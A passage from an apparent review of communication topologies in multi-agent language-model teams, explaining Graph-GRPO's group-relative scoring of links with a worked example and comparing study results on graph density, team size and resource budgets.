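The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. In the word game, agents settled on the same word on every graph for 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. The graph mostly determined how long the agents took to reach an outcome that depended mostly on the model. Both studies used simple, repeated exchanges between pairs of agents, so their results may not carry over to teams that write software or research a question.

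Unlike AgentsNet, the word game allowed up to 100,000 rounds, compared with 11 to 15 for the sparse 100-agent graphs above. Its agents also did not have to work out how to relay information, because local matching was enough.

### Comparing graphs in groups: Graph-GRPO

Many methods now choose the graph automatically. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists methods that prune unneeded links, decide which agents take part, or generate a graph for each task. Most of the leading methods train by reinforcement learning, with the graph as an action. Graph-GRPO does too, and its new idea is to compare several graphs for the same question.

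Its generator is a small neural network that reads the question and each agent's role, then assigns a probability to every possible link. A mask sets the probability of any backward link to zero, so information flows only from earlier to later agents and no loop can form. The network does not learn the order of the agents. During training, it samples each remaining link with its assigned probability. Afterwards, it keeps the links with a probability above 0.5. Training does not change the language models.

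Earlier methods often sampled a single graph per question and used the answer's correctness as the reward. If the question is easy, almost any graph leads to a correct answer, so the generator learns to favor every link in the sampled graph, useful or not. If the answer is wrong, the reward is zero and the generator learns nothing.

Graph-GRPO instead draws 16 graphs for the same question, runs the team on each and scores every link by the share of correct answers among the graphs that contain it. Suppose it drew only four graphs for four agents:

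| Graph | 1 → 4 | 2 → 4 | 3 → 4 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | right |
| B | yes | no | yes | right |
| C | no | yes | yes | wrong |
| D | no | yes | no | wrong |

Link 1 → 4 scores 1, link 2 → 4 scores 1/3 and link 3 → 4 scores 1/2. Graph-GRPO subtracts the average, 0.61, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.28, which gives about 1.4, −1.0 and −0.4. Training therefore makes the first link more likely and the other two less likely. A method that drew only graph A would strengthen 1 → 4 and 2 → 4 equally.

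The generator learns nothing if all 16 graphs succeed, which removes one source of noise, or if all 16 fail, so very hard questions remain a problem. Some noise remains because a link with a probability of 0.5 appears in only about eight graphs. If half of all answers are correct, its score has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Dividing by the standard deviation can also enlarge small chance differences. If one of the 16 graphs fails and contains half of the links, those links might score 7/8 and the rest 1. The normalized scores are then −1 and +1, as large as if the links had mattered a great deal.

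*Graph-GRPO* reports the following percentages of correct answers for teams of four to six agents built on GPT-3.5:

| | Average of six benchmarks | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.80 | 71.39 |
| Complete graph | 82.16 | 79.03 |
| Chain | 84.53 | 81.37 |
| Random graph | 85.33 | 82.66 |
| Debate among all agents | 87.53 | 84.70 |
| EIB-Learner, the best earlier method | 91.38 | 89.15 |
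| Graph-GRPO | 92.45 | 91.25 |

EIB-Learner, which trains on single graphs, already achieved most of the gain over fixed graphs, and the group comparison added 1.07 points. Part of the method's advantage comes from scoring links individually. When every link in a graph received the same score, the average across three benchmarks fell from 92.49 to 90.67.

The paper gives evidence about final accuracy, not the more stable training described in its title. It takes its results for the other methods from an earlier paper and includes no learning curves or spread across random seeds, so stability during training and between runs remains untested. Training also takes a lot of compute, since each question requires 16 runs of the whole team. The final graphs used few tokens, about as many as methods that prune links.

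### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. In the consensus puzzle, one agent's value has to reach everyone, and a fully connected graph delivers it in one round. In financial analysis, agents can work separately but need someone to combine and check their findings. In drafting, the text improves as it passes from one agent to the next, which suits a DAG. None of these tasks requires two agents to commit to an action at the same moment, as the hunting game does.

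Density had different effects even on similar tasks. The complete graph did worse than the chain in the Graph-GRPO comparison, while the densest DAG did better than the chain on average in the MacNet tests. The two methods handle text differently, and MacNet's rule of passing on only the draft may keep agents from having too much to read. In both studies, a random graph did better than the fully connected one, which suggests that some links can be removed without much loss. The strong result for debate, where every agent sees every other agent's answer, is evidence against a general rule that dense graphs do badly.

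Studies also differ in how they account for the resources that communication uses. Kim and colleagues gave the team and the single agent the same budget, so every message left less of it for reasoning. Hybrid teams took 6.2 times as many turns as one agent and solved slightly fewer tasks on average. MacNet's growth curve shows quality without adjusting for the resources that additional agents use. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) uses a time limit that runs while agents think, write and wait, so a slow discussion leaves less time to act. A dense graph with few rounds could do well under such a limit, while a chain that keeps most agents waiting would lose time.

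The best team size also depends on how tokens are counted. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building apps used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents. Total use kept rising with team size, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall. The per-agent figure also does not show which team size builds the best app. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents with two Google models, and the weaker model did best with seven.

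A team can change its communication graph during a task. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) tested five agents that planned a software system and switched between a ring and a complete graph depending on how much they disagreed. The switching team was more efficient than one that used either graph throughout.

Model strength is harder to account for, because the studies used very different models. MacNet and Graph-GRPO outperformed a single GPT-3.5 agent, which made many mistakes that a team could correct. Kim and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that teams helped less where a single agent already did well. Dhayalkar's largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the drift toward false beliefs in that study may not occur in much larger models.

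Such weaknesses can disappear quickly. In a different experiment, Orogat and colleagues required models to write plans in a strict format. A small model broke the format on 84.7% of questions in one benchmark, while three models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, never did. Orogat and colleagues did not repeat the consensus puzzle across models. A stronger model might work out a relay scheme on a sparse graph, which would remove the fully connected graph's main advantage.
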